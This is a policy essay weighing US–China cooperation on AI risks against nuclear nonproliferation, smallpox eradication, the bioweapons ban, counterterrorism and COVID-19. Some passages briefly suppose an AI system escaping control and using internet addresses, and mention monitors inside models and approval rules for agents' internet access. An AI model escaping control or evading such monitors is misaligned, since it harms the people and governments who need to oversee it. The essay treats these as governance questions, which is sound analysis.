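If the US and China decided which model weights anyone may publish, they would limit the rest of the world's choice of models without consulting it. They would keep the strongest models for their own armies, spies and companies, and other countries would have to rent what they were offered. Suppliers can also refuse to rent, and ABC News notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access in China. Users of a downloaded model avoid that risk and can keep their data private. Mozilla's report describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for Māori, which has almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal.

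A narrow rule would not affect these uses. For example, a ban on publishing models with expert-level virology skills would not cover the cassava model, which is small enough to fit on a phone. Countries with weak hospitals might also benefit most from such a ban, since an engineered pandemic could hit them hardest.

Limits on hacking ability are harder to defend. The K3.1 Pro results suggest that a model that programs very well will also be good at breaking into software. A strict limit on hacking ability would therefore deny everyone the best general-purpose open models while American and Chinese companies kept selling access to closed ones, and it would be largely fair to call that a cartel.

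Delaying the release of a model's weights would do less damage than banning it. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own service for 12 days before it published the weights. If both governments required a gap of several months for models with strong hacking skills, software makers everywhere could use the hosted version to find and repair flaws, and other countries would still get the weights. A delay wouldn't work for models that could help make biological weapons, and a ban on releasing their weights is easier to justify, because nobody can protect the human population against such weapons in a few months.

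Excluded countries could also undermine a policy they resented. They could release their own models, as a Swiss public consortium has already done, training a national model on public supercomputers and publishing its weights, data and code. They could also refuse to help track chips, which would require cooperation from places such as Singapore. Washington and Beijing also compete for customers in these countries, so whichever withheld more would lose business to the other. The two governments would probably have to offer something in return, as the nuclear powers did when they promised civilian nuclear technology to states that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. They could give defenders in other countries early access to the best hosted models, and give those countries a say in where the limits are set.

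## How the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against nuclear proliferation

The United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other with nuclear weapons, yet from the late 1960s they worked together to keep other countries from getting them. People who want the United States and China to manage AI dangers jointly often cite this record, because the two countries cooperated while remaining enemies. But their cooperation took years to arrange, and the first attempt, which was aimed at China, failed.

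### Kennedy's approach to Moscow in 1963

The Soviet Union had helped China towards a bomb in the 1950s and promised it a sample weapon, but relations soured and Moscow ended the aid without delivering one. One adviser recalled that President Kennedy thought a Chinese test was likely to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to reconstruct how Kennedy tried to enlist the Soviets against China's nuclear programme.

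In April 1963, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff advised that using force against China was unrealistic, partly because a war might escalate. But they thought Soviet cooperation could make the difference between escalation and a quick Chinese retreat. W. Averell Harriman, a veteran diplomat, had already suggested a trade in which Moscow would help with the Chinese bomb that Washington feared, and Washington would help with the West German bomb that Moscow feared.

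The main obstacle was the Multilateral Force, a proposed fleet of nuclear missiles under NATO control that would give West Germany and other allies a role in decisions about nuclear weapons. In May, Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, raised China over lunch with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Dobrynin complained about the force and refused to discuss China. A Pentagon official, Arthur Barber, then drew up a series of joint steps, starting with Soviet persuasion and ending with air strikes on Chinese nuclear sites. Barber expected Moscow to refuse unless Washington dropped or greatly changed the force. Kennedy was willing to consider giving it up, but Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, objected that the allies were too deeply involved. Harriman wrote in *Telegram 236 from London, July 12* that American negotiators planned to tell the Soviets that the force would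 not spread nuclear weapons.

Harriman reached Moscow on 14 July 1963 to negotiate a ban on most nuclear tests. *Moscow and Arms Control* (Clemens, 1965) records that, in a statement dated the same day, the Soviet Communist Party told its Chinese critics that "the atomic bomb does not adhere to the class principle" and destroys everybody within range. An American official could have written much the same. Yet when Harriman raised the Chinese programme, Khrushchev played down the danger, predicting that China would become "more restrained" once it had the bomb. He also said he could not isolate Beijing while France was rejecting the test ban too. In *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, Harriman proposed giving less emphasis to any broader agreement against spreading nuclear weapons. The Soviets had brushed the subject off several times, and he expected them to bring up the Multilateral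 Force if he persisted.

Khrushchev was probably more worried about a Chinese bomb than he admitted. In September 1963, a State Department intelligence report, *Soviet Attitude Toward Chinese Communist Acquisition Of A Nuclear-Weapons Capability* (Hughes, 1963), concluded that the Soviet leadership clearly opposed one. But Khrushchev could hardly join the Americans against a fellow communist state. China's official news agency was already accusing Washington of "going all out to woo Soviet co-operation" against China, the N.Z. Press Association reported. In September 1964, President Johnson's advisers still saw possibilities for joint action with Moscow, according to *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001). No joint action followed, and China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

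The United States and the Soviet Union both opposed China's nuclear bomb but did not act together to stop it. Kennedy wanted Khrushchev to help coerce China, nominally a Soviet ally, but made no firm offer in return. Later cooperation was easier for Moscow to accept because it addressed the prospect of a nuclear-armed West Germany and applied the same rule to every country without nuclear weapons.

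### The bargain of 1968

Johnson stopped pressing for the Multilateral Force at the end of 1964, by which time few European governments wanted it. In late 1966, American and Soviet negotiators agreed on the key article of what became the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). The article barred countries with nuclear weapons from transferring them, or control over them, to anyone else. This ruled out a jointly owned fleet but allowed American weapons to stay in West Germany as long as Americans controlled them. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in 1970.

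The treaty recognises as nuclear powers the five countries that had exploded a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. They may keep their weapons but must not help others get them. All other members promise not to acquire any, and let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that their nuclear material stays in civilian use. In return, the nuclear powers promised credible progress towards disarmament and help with peaceful nuclear technology (H-Diplo/ISSF, *Forum, No. 8*, 2015).

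| Party | What it gave up | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The Multilateral Force and the option of arming its allies | Fewer new nuclear states, including among Soviet allies |
| Soviet Union | Its objection to American weapons in West Germany and the option of arming its own allies | A West Germany without its own bomb |
| Countries without nuclear weapons | The right to build them | Civilian technology, a promise of disarmament, and neighbours bound by the same rule |

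Neither superpower had to scrap any weapons to cooperate. The Soviet arsenal roughly quadrupled between 1968 and the mid-1980s, so the two governments were trying to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons while their own arms race continued.

They also bribed and threatened some of their allies into signing. The two governments supported the same treaty while worrying about different countries. Moscow worried most about West Germany. A Soviet diplomat at the United Nations said "The treaty is directed against the FRG" (West Germany), and added that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension. The historian Leopoldo Nuti cites this document in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux, 2017), a scholarly debate about the history of nonproliferation. The Americans had been most alarmed about China, which kept its bomb and didn't join the treaty until 1992.

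### Supplier groups and the South African test site

The treaty left exporters to work out which goods needed safeguards. A group of them called the Zangger Committee published a list in 1974. That May, India, which had refused to join the treaty, exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The United States, the Soviet Union and five other exporters began meeting in London in 1975 and agreed on common conditions for nuclear sales. They became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Unlike the Zangger Committee, the new group included France, a major exporter that had not joined the treaty.

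Common conditions helped keep strict exporters from losing business to lax ones, as a shared standard for screening DNA orders would today. Each government gave up some sales in return for some assurance that its rivals would do the same. The group could not force its members to comply, and West Germany went ahead with a deal to sell enrichment technology to Brazil.

The most striking case of US–Soviet cooperation came in August 1977, after Soviet satellites spotted what looked like preparations for a nuclear test in South Africa's Kalahari Desert. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, alerted President Carter and asked for help stopping it. American intelligence photographed the site and reached the same conclusion. The United States, Britain, France and West Germany then pressed South Africa not to test. South Africa denied planning a test and abandoned the site.

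Moscow's warning revealed something about what its satellites could see, but it also brought a political gain by embarrassing the West over its ties with the apartheid government. Carter did not need to trust Brezhnev's motives, because the Americans could check the warning themselves. A warning through the US–China incident channel would work equally well if it contained something the other side could check, such as the internet addresses an escaped AI system was using.

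The warning prevented a test, but South Africa continued its programme and built six bombs in secret. It dismantled them around the end of the Cold War and joined the treaty in 1991.

### Why the superpowers cooperated

*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) combines two older explanations of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty in one game-theoretic model. The treaty has been described as a grand bargain, in which most countries gave up the bomb willingly because others did the same, and as a cartel that the superpowers imposed on everyone else. Coe and Vaynman argue that neither explanation is sufficient alone. Some states want the bomb whatever their neighbours do, so the superpowers have to coerce them. But coercion takes so many resources that the superpowers can sustain it only if most countries comply without it.

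This cooperation has been called "collusion" because the superpowers reached their understanding in private and at other countries' expense. Each also needed the other's restraint. If Washington cut off an ally that was building a bomb, Moscow could offer that ally protection and win it over, and Washington could do the same to Moscow. A superpower that opposed proliferation alone might therefore lose an ally and still fail to stop it from building a bomb.

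Until well into the 1960s, both superpowers saw advantages in helping selected allies with nuclear weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that experience changed their minds. France tested a bomb in 1960 and then defied Washington within NATO, while China became Moscow's open opponent. Both superpowers concluded that allies with their own bombs were harder to control. Coe and Vaynman tested the model on data on how the superpowers reacted when countries refused to join the treaty or broke its rules. They conclude that the system substantially reduced proliferation, although earlier studies had found otherwise.

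Nuti instead argues that the superpowers cooperated because the Soviet Union had gained the ability to strike the United States and both needed to stabilise Europe, above all by settling the German question. He sees nonproliferation as partly a product of that wider change. The historian James Cameron, in *What History Can Teach*, similarly interprets arms control as part of a strategy to prevent war by containing challenges to the two powers' dominance.

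If Nuti is right, the United States and China may have to settle some of their larger disputes before they can jointly police the spread of AI, but if Coe and Vaynman are right, a few bad experiences with other countries' AI might be enough. The timing fits both accounts, since the French and Chinese bombs and the growth of the Soviet arsenal all came before the treaty. Cooperation didn't require good relations, however. American aircraft were bombing North Vietnam, a Soviet ally, while the two governments negotiated, and the South African warning came when the détente of the early 1970s was already fading.

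Other scholars give most of the credit to the United States. Francis Gavin argues that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, to friends as well as enemies, was a central aim of American strategy from 1945, and that Washington pursued it through treaties, coercion and reassurance. In 1976, for example, South Korea gave up plans to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium under American pressure. Reassurance mostly meant security guarantees, promises to defend an ally so that it doesn't need its own bomb. Hal Brands, another reviewer in the debate that Maddux introduced, wonders how much of the restraint shown by front-line allies such as West Germany came from the guarantees themselves and how much from the American troops stationed there.

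These explanations are compatible with collusion. South Korea was vulnerable to American pressure because it depended on Washington for protection and could not turn to Moscow instead. A country that Washington denies advanced AI today can often turn to China, whose companies publish capable models for anyone to download. American pressure alone would therefore achieve less, which strengthens the case for a joint policy if Beijing can be persuaded to join. Security guarantees may persuade a government such as Japan's not to build a bomb, but they would do little to restrain terrorists and other private groups.

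### Where the cooperation failed

The superpowers tended to enforce the rule against proliferation when it didn't conflict with their other interests. Moscow did not criticize India's 1974 nuclear test. Nuti, drawing on the work of the historian Balazs Szalontai, explains that West Germany was by then committed to the treaty and that a nuclear India might help to balance China. Washington likewise set aside its objections to the Pakistani bomb after Soviet troops invaded neighbouring Afghanistan in 1979, because it needed Pakistan's help against them. Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, said of those objections that "we will now set that aside for the time being".

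Washington also reached an understanding with Israel, which had developed nuclear weapons by the late 1960s, that Israel would neither test the weapons nor announce that it had them. Nonproliferation, as Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller see it, includes this kind of arrangement, which they also describe with South Africa and Pakistan, because an open test might have prompted other countries to follow. The arrangements may have had that benefit, but Washington had failed in its original aim of preventing those bombs.

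China did more damage from outside the system. According to American intelligence, it helped Pakistan design a bomb and produce weapons material in the early 1980s. A network run by the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan later sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea, and the documents Libya surrendered included plans for a Chinese warhead. China joined the NPT in 1992 and the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. A power excluded from an agreement between two others can undermine it, and joining later does not take back the knowledge it has already shared.

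President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be as many as 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, but more than sixty years later there are nine. It is hard to know how much of the difference is due to US–Soviet cooperation. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours diplomatic restraint, argued in January 2026 that the United States, Russia and China should revive such cooperation, because a world with more nuclear states would threaten all three and erode their dominance. Preserving that dominance might appeal less to countries without nuclear weapons.

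### Locks for nuclear weapons

The superpowers also cooperated to prevent accidents with the weapons they already had. For example, the United States shared the basic design of permissive action links. An early link was essentially a combination lock that kept a weapon from working until someone entered a code, and Soviet engineers could build their own version without showing it to the Americans.

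Jeffrey Ding (2024) compared this success with other cases in which the United States shared, or failed to share, nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. As *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) summarises, Ding finds that the outcome depended on how complex the technology was and how far the two sides trusted each other. Later locks were embedded deep in the warhead, so engineers could not discuss how to install one without revealing how the weapon worked. By the 1990s, when Chinese scientists might have benefited from American help, the technology had become sensitive and the two countries lacked the trust needed to share it. The remaining contacts between American and Chinese weapons laboratories ended in 1999, after a congressional committee accused China of stealing warhead designs.

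American and Russian laboratories spent much of the 1990s working together to guard Russian nuclear material. They had already cooperated in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, when scientists from each side measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. As Bucknall and colleagues note, the experiment helped arms control agreements to progress. Technical contact can thus build some of the trust that more demanding cooperation requires, but it has to start with simple projects.

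The same distinction applies to AI. An American company could explain to a Chinese one why two employees should have to approve any change to an AI agent's internet access, and the Chinese company could adopt the rule without revealing anything. Helping it install a monitor inside an unreleased model would be more like fitting a modern lock, since the American engineers would have to learn how the model worked.

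### How AI compares

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that AI has many civilian uses, changes quickly, and consists largely of software, which is hard to detect. They also object that private companies develop AI and that experts disagree about its risks. These objections are all correct, but some count more than others against a joint policy on proliferation.

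| Question | Nuclear weapons in 1968 | AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the rivals already have it? | Yes, both | Dangerous models, yes; superintelligence, no |
| Can others see it spread? | Often, through large plants and tests | Published weights, yes; stolen copies, seldom |
| Who owns it? | Governments | Mostly private companies |
| Is there a physical bottleneck? | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips, mainly for training |
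| What do third parties get? | Civilian technology and a promise of disarmament | Nothing agreed |
| How fast does it change? | Over decades | Over months |

Whether the rivals already have the technology matters most. The superpowers gave up relatively little under the NPT because it restricted what others could acquire. The United States and China are in a similar position with models that can help people break into computers, and could restrict their publication while keeping them for their own use. With superintelligence, each would have to give up something it hoped to build. That is closer to the situation in 1946, when the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan and the Soviet Union refused. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues think the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest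 in limiting the bomb's spread. They doubt that a similar agreement on AI is likely until the major powers share an idea of what stability would mean. This is a serious objection to a deal on superintelligence, but a rule that kept the most dangerous hacking models off the internet would need much less agreement about the future.

The comparison is also weaker because nuclear programmes were easier to detect than the spread of AI models, though people sometimes exaggerate how easy they were to follow. American analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, mistook a plant at Baotou for a plutonium factory and were surprised when the bomb turned out to contain uranium. But they knew that China had a programme, and everyone knew when it had tested a bomb. A criminal group may copy a stolen model without anyone noticing. Models mainly spread when companies publish their weights, which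 they do openly, but other governments may learn of a release too late. The Soviet Union, by contrast, spotted South Africa's nuclear test site before anyone used it. Governments would therefore need to test models before release.

Private ownership of AI is a weaker objection to similar cooperation than it seems. Governments owned the nuclear bombs, but private companies built many of the civilian reactors whose technology could help a country make a bomb. In the supplier groups, each government licensed its own exporters. Washington and Beijing could do the same with companies that publish model weights, and neither would have to control the other's companies. Companies would lobby against such rules, and American ones might challenge them in court.

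**The physical bottleneck** applies only partly to AI. Every nuclear bomb uses up several kilograms of uranium or plutonium that must be produced, so a country that steals enough for one bomb can make only one, whereas anyone who steals a model's weights can make unlimited copies. Chips are still a bottleneck for training new frontier models, but Hatz notes, citing Sastry and colleagues, that they are harder to detect than nuclear material because they aren't radioactive. Mauricio Baker, whose work Hatz also reviews, is more hopeful, arguing that checking compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as past nuclear verification if inspectors concentrated on chips and governments developed the methods in advance. That would help enforce limits on training, but not on the use of published weights.

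The United States and the Soviet Union also each had their own uranium and plutonium, whereas the United States now withholds the best AI chips from China, its potential partner.

**What third parties receive** is a political choice, so the lack of an offer to them on AI doesn't weaken the analogy in the same way. Some proposals already copy the nuclear bargain. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" would have countries regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and jointly restrict supplies to countries that stay outside. Still, it would be harder to persuade other countries to accept a bargain over AI. In 1968, most countries had no bomb to give up and could gain reactors. Today they can download strong AI models for free, and the United States and China would be asking them to accept less than they have. The nuclear powers' record would add to the difficulty, since other countries have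 long complained that those powers never disarmed.

Rapid technical change is a problem for any treaty that fixes a limit in its text. Ireland proposed an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons at the United Nations in 1958, and when the treaty was ready ten years later, those weapons were still recognisably the same technology. Openly released AI models now match the abilities of closed ones within months, so a limit negotiated this year might be obsolete before governments ratified it.

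Another difference, which may matter as much as the others, is that the worst effects of AI are still forecasts, whereas the destruction of Hiroshima left little doubt about what a nuclear weapon could do. Kennedy and Khrushchev did not have to persuade each other that the bomb was dangerous, even though they disagreed about how China would behave once it had one.

Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison can still be useful, for instance by showing which nuclear policies would fail if governments copied them for AI. That is a good reason to study the history, but it doesn't show that an AI treaty would work. The supplier groups are a better model for an AI agreement than the treaty, since exporters could change their lists without every country having to ratify the changes. A supplier group for AI would have to work much faster than the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which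 published its guidelines in 1978 and did not meet again until 1991.

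## Other shared dangers between rivals

Rivals have also faced shared dangers other than nuclear proliferation, with very different results. The United States and the Soviet Union helped rid the world of smallpox, but the Soviet Union secretly broke the ban on biological weapons that the two had negotiated. After 2001, the United States and China exchanged useful information about terrorists but disagreed over who counted as a terrorist. COVID-19 later further strained relations between them.

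Four questions help compare these cases. Did both governments consider the danger a high priority? Could each tell whether the other was cheating? Did the joint step weaken either side relative to the other? Could one side blame the other for the danger?

### Smallpox

The most common form of smallpox killed about a third of the people who caught it, and the disease killed perhaps 300 million people in the twentieth century. By the late 1950s, vaccination had ended its regular spread in Europe and North America, but travellers still brought it in from elsewhere. In 1958, the Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, asked the World Health Organization (WHO) to eradicate the disease and offered 25 million doses of vaccine a year.

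The United States showed little interest in the smallpox proposal. It was funding a WHO campaign against malaria. Manela's *A Pox on Your Narrative* describes the proposal as a Soviet attempt to seize the initiative in international health. Without American support, the programme had a budget of $100,000 to $200,000 a year, one medical officer in Geneva and four staff in the field.

President Johnson changed course in 1965 and backed smallpox eradication. The malaria campaign was failing, the Vietnam War was hurting America's reputation in poor countries, and eradicating smallpox looked cheap and uncontroversial. It would also save money. According to CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication*, the United States was spending $15 million to $20 million a year to control smallpox at home and eventually spent $32 million on the global campaign, about two years of those costs. The Soviet Union had eliminated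 the disease at home by 1936 but still had hundreds of imported cases a year.

| | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine given directly to affected countries | 1.4 billion doses | 190 million doses |
| Vaccine given through the WHO | 298 million doses | 2.4 million doses |
| Other contributions | Researchers, staff and a laboratory in Moscow | $25 million in direct payments, over 100 technical staff and a laboratory in Atlanta |

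Other countries also contributed a good deal of money, and local people made up most of the field staff. The last natural case occurred in 1977.

Moscow objected at first when an American, Donald Henderson, became head of the programme. A Soviet official later told him that they had "checked you out" and would support him. When some Soviet vaccine proved to be of poor quality, Henderson resolved the problem privately and told colleagues not to discuss such problems openly. Manela thinks the collaboration worked partly because top leaders on both sides paid it little attention after approving it, which left specialists free to do the work. The WHO also helped by taking credit that neither superpower would have given the other.

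The smallpox campaign required little trust between the American and Soviet governments. Laboratories could test the vaccine, and almost everyone who caught smallpox developed a recognisable rash. A country that sent too few doses would have slowed the campaign without gaining any military advantage. The disease persisted mainly in South America, Asia and Africa, so neither superpower could blame the other for it. Their rivalry even helped, because both wanted influence in the countries that needed the vaccine. American officials told anti-communists at home that disease and poverty bred communism.

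### The ban on biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme. He also endorsed the principles of a British draft treaty against such weapons, which only Canada had supported until then. The United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. Moscow initially opposed the British proposal, which treated biological weapons separately from chemical ones, but changed its position in 1971 and negotiated the final text with Washington. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and did not provide for routine inspections.

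At about the same time, the Soviet leadership decided to expand its own programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971. From about 1972, Soviet scientists used genetic engineering to try to create bacteria and viruses better suited to war than natural ones. Many of them worked for Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug business. *Bioweapons from Russia* (Issues in Science and Technology) counts five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and factories in the programme, and reports that its full size became known only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had violated the convention, but Russian officials under Vladimir Putin have claimed that it was purely defensive.

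Soviet leaders knew that this research could kill their own people. In 1937, a weapons scientist who had unknowingly caught plague in an experiment travelled to Moscow and infected two others, and all three died. The authorities moved the institute to an island about 350 kilometres away and continued the work. Their successors expanded the programme, but their reasons are uncertain because the documents remain secret. Zilinskas suggests that part of the pressure came from biologists whose field had fallen behind and who chose to "play the military card" to bring genetic engineering into Soviet science.

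The convention had no inspections, so a country could easily break it in secret. It also made cheating more tempting, because a country that kept its biological weapons after its rival had destroyed them would have a monopoly. The treaty required little of Washington because Nixon had already given the weapons up, but this may also have left the United States with less to offer in exchange for inspections. Biological weapons were only partly a common threat, since much of the danger to each side came from the other's weapons.

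The Soviet Union was therefore developing some viruses as weapons while it supplied most of the vaccine against another, smallpox. Sandakhchiev recalls in *We'd Better Think Twice Before Eradicating All Smallpox Virus Stocks* that even during the eradication campaign, the superpowers suspected each other of wanting to use smallpox research for weapons. The vaccinators kept working despite this suspicion because they didn't need to know what the other side's military laboratories were doing.

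### Terrorism after 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, China promised to help the United States fight terrorism. President Bush announced the following January that "a common danger is erasing old rivalries". Eight days later, CIA director George Tenet testified that the attacks had not changed "the fundamentals" of China's approach to the United States. Tenet's judgement has held up better. *U.S.-China Counterterrorism Cooperation* (Kan, 2010), a report for Congress, concludes that the cooperation was limited and stabilised relations without transforming them.

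However, the two governments did agree to hold regular talks on terrorism and its financing, and an FBI attaché arrived at the US embassy in Beijing in 2002. China joined an American scheme to check shipping containers before they left for US ports, and a US customs team began work in Shanghai in 2005. Chinese authorities also helped with the case of the "Portland Six", a group from Oregon who had travelled to China to try to reach Afghanistan and fight for the Taliban. According to the USC US-China Institute, hotel records and other Chinese information were instrumental in obtaining guilty pleas.

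The two governments agreed that terrorism was dangerous but disagreed about who the terrorists were. Beijing was most concerned about militants among the Uyghurs, a largely Muslim people in the north-western region of Xinjiang. In December 2001, the State Department's counter-terrorism coordinator rejected the Chinese view that these "East Turkestan" forces were terrorists. But in August 2002, after months of talks with Beijing, Washington put one Uyghur group, the East Turkistan Islamic Movement (ETIM), on a terrorist list. The American official who announced the listing also thanked China for its support at the United Nations.

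US officials denied that the listing was a concession and cited evidence that ETIM had links to al-Qaeda. Kan's account leaves room for doubt. Few people had heard of ETIM before China publicised it, and a US appeals court noted in 2009 that the government had not presented enough evidence of a link. But two months later, the US Treasury said that ETIM's leader had belonged to al-Qaeda's leadership council as of 2005. Washington refused to list any other Uyghur organisation or to hand China the 22 Uyghurs it had held at Guantánamo Bay. By 2010, it had sent 17 of them to Albania, Bermuda, Palau and Switzerland.

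In November 2020, the United States took ETIM off one of its terrorist lists, and Beijing sharply condemned the move, according to DW's *US removes China-condemned group from terror list* (2020). The US State Department's *Country Report on Terrorism 2020* says Washington had seen no credible evidence for more than a decade that the group still existed. Washington kept ETIM on another list to meet its UN obligations. The same report accuses China of using counter-terrorism as a pretext for genocide in Xinjiang. Raffaello Pantucci, a security researcher in London, told the South China Morning Post that the shared listing had been "a possible point of engagement" that was now gone.

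An article in The Diplomat (2025) argues that listing ETIM again, this time as a foreign terrorist organisation, would help win Chinese cooperation. It might, but human rights groups feared the 2002 listing had helped Beijing justify repression. The disagreement continued at the Security Council in September 2026, where a Chinese envoy, Sun Lei, called terrorism "the common enemy of mankind" but also criticised some countries' "double standards" and named ETIM as a continuing threat, according to Xinhua's *China calls for solidarity, cooperation to fight terrorism* (2026).

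Police from the two countries have found it easier to work together against ordinary crime, which both governments define in much the same way. In April 2026, their anti-drug agencies arrested five suspects in coordinated operations. In July, the United States sent China a suspect in a kidnapping and murder, and China handed over a fugitive wanted for violent crimes. The two countries have no extradition treaty, as Xinhua's *China-U.S. law enforcement cooperation serves public interests, promotes stable ties* (2026) points out.

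Neither country gave up much advantage in such exchanges, although neither could tell what the other was holding back. But the wider war on terrorism brought American forces to Central Asia, which increased China's fear of encirclement. In 2005, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional group that includes China and Russia, called for a deadline for the American-led coalition to stop using bases in the group's member countries.

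### COVID-19

COVID-19 threatened both the United States and China. It killed more than a million Americans and led China to lock down entire cities, and for a time both governments treated it as their most urgent problem. Yet it did not bring them together in 2020, which suggests that a grave shared danger is not enough to make rivals cooperate.

There was some cooperation at first. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, which allowed laboratories elsewhere to start designing tests and vaccines. But China was reluctant to share information about cases. CSIS describes WHO staff trying to get more information from Beijing without losing contact with it. Critics judged the WHO too conciliatory, and Washington accused it of being "China-centric" and temporarily halted its funding. President Trump called the disease "the Chinese virus", while a Chinese foreign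 ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army might have brought it to Wuhan, where doctors first identified it.

The information other countries most needed, full details of the first cases, was also the most embarrassing for China. It would have helped them prepare, but could also have exposed official mistakes and strengthened foreign demands for compensation. Sharing it could have damaged China's reputation, though not its armed forces, at a time when the US and Chinese governments were both presenting their handling of the pandemic as proof that their political systems worked.

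Outsiders could also discover only part of what China was withholding. They could sequence the virus once it reached them, but they could not count early infections in Wuhan or inspect laboratory records without China's permission. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory accident. The WHO, which had served as neutral ground for the United States and the Soviet Union during the smallpox campaign, became part of the quarrel between the United States and China.

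### What the four cases support

| Case | Both ranked the danger highly? | Cheating visible? | Cost in relative advantage? | Could one side blame the other? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | Enough to pay for a cheap programme | Mostly | Very little | No |
| Biological weapons | Doubtful in Moscow | No | Yes, if the other side cheated | Yes |
| Terrorism | Yes, but they feared different groups | Partly | Little for police work, more for military bases | Increasingly |
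| COVID-19 | Yes | Partly | Little military cost, but a risk to reputation | Yes |

Rivals seem to work together best when the joint step requires little sacrifice, each can see what the other has done, and neither is the source of the danger. The severity of the danger doesn't explain why some of these efforts succeeded and others failed. Cooperation broke down over COVID-19, which alarmed both governments, but succeeded against smallpox, which got little sustained attention from top leaders.

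The most informative comparison is between smallpox and biological weapons, because the United States and the Soviet Union dealt with both during the 1970s. The Soviet Union delivered smallpox vaccine, which others could count and test, but violated the ban on biological weapons, where nobody could check compliance. The comparison can't show whether secrecy or the prospect of a monopoly mattered more, because the ban involved both.

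Four cases are a weak basis for a general rule. Four yes-or-no questions have 16 possible combinations of answers, and these cases cover only a few of them. The cases were also chosen because they turned out differently, so they cannot be used to estimate how often shared dangers lead to cooperation. The answers in the table are judgements made with hindsight, and it is easy to decide that a danger invited blame once two governments have blamed each other.

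Other differences could explain the results just as well. Smallpox had an effective vaccine and no animal host, whereas the malaria campaign failed largely because mosquitoes became resistant to the insecticide DDT. Relations between Washington and Beijing were also much worse in 2020 than in 2002, so the pandemic might have divided them even if it had begun in a third country.

With those reservations, the comparison suggests considering each AI danger separately. Common rules for screening DNA orders resemble the smallpox campaign in that they are cheap and each country could check the other's compliance. An unverified limit on training powerful models would be closer to the Biological Weapons Convention, under which cheating was hidden and tempting.

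An escaped AI system might cause the same kind of dispute as COVID-19. Yang argues that the Cold War hotline is a poor template for most AI risk, because only a few states have nuclear arsenals, and they keep them in known places under chains of command. Yang would rather treat AI risk like a pathogen, but the pandemic is a discouraging precedent. The government that could warn others earliest may also have the most to hide. Washington and Beijing could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance not to punish a country for an accident it reports promptly, although either might break that promise if the damage were severe.

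## How highly each government ranks these risks

On 14 September 2026, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) recounts that China's foreign ministry rebuked Amodei the same day for his essay on AI risk. Also that day, a Chinese standards committee published a framework warning that AI might develop beyond human control.

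Joint management of a shared danger requires governments that will make sacrifices to reduce it, and statements like these don't show whether the two governments would. Their rules, budgets and institutions suggest that both care enough about AI risks to run tests, write guidelines and hold talks. Neither has yet accepted slower AI development at home to reduce those risks.

### How to infer a government's priorities

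A speech is weak evidence that a government ranks these risks highly, because the government gives up almost nothing to make it. Committing staff and money is stronger evidence, and so is adopting binding rules, because companies resist them. The most convincing evidence is a government giving up something it wants to reduce the risks.

Both governments have placed burdens on their AI industries to address other dangers they rank near the top. Washington accepts lost sales to stay ahead of China by barring American companies from selling their best AI chips there. Beijing makes developers of public chatbots pass a security assessment before release, which delays them but lets the government control what the chatbots tell people. Neither government has imposed a comparable nationwide burden on its AI industry to prevent biological terrorism or loss of control.

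A government's refusal to slow AI development doesn't necessarily mean it ranks the risks low. It may fear a catastrophe but expect its rival to carry on. A fairer test is whether it takes measures that would help regardless of what its rival does, such as screening DNA orders and making AI developers report serious incidents. Neither country requires all DNA suppliers to screen orders. China requires incident reporting nationally, while in the United States the main requirements come from individual states.

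### What Washington says

The fullest written statement of American priorities is the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which presents AI as a race that the United States must win. Most of its recommendations are about building AI faster, and it encourages companies to publish open-weight models. The plan treats misuse as a national security threat, but one to be managed without slowing AI development. It recommends that CAISI test frontier models for their usefulness in cyberattacks and in making chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It also calls for research on how to understand and control AI systems.

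Trump's own statements have varied more. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, a newsletter from the Washington think tank SCSP (2026), reports that in September 2026 he denounced efforts to constrain AI as a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China. Before meeting Xi later that month, he wrote that AI would be a big topic but added, "I want to leave it exactly where it is." After the summit, he said he still intended to outpace China.

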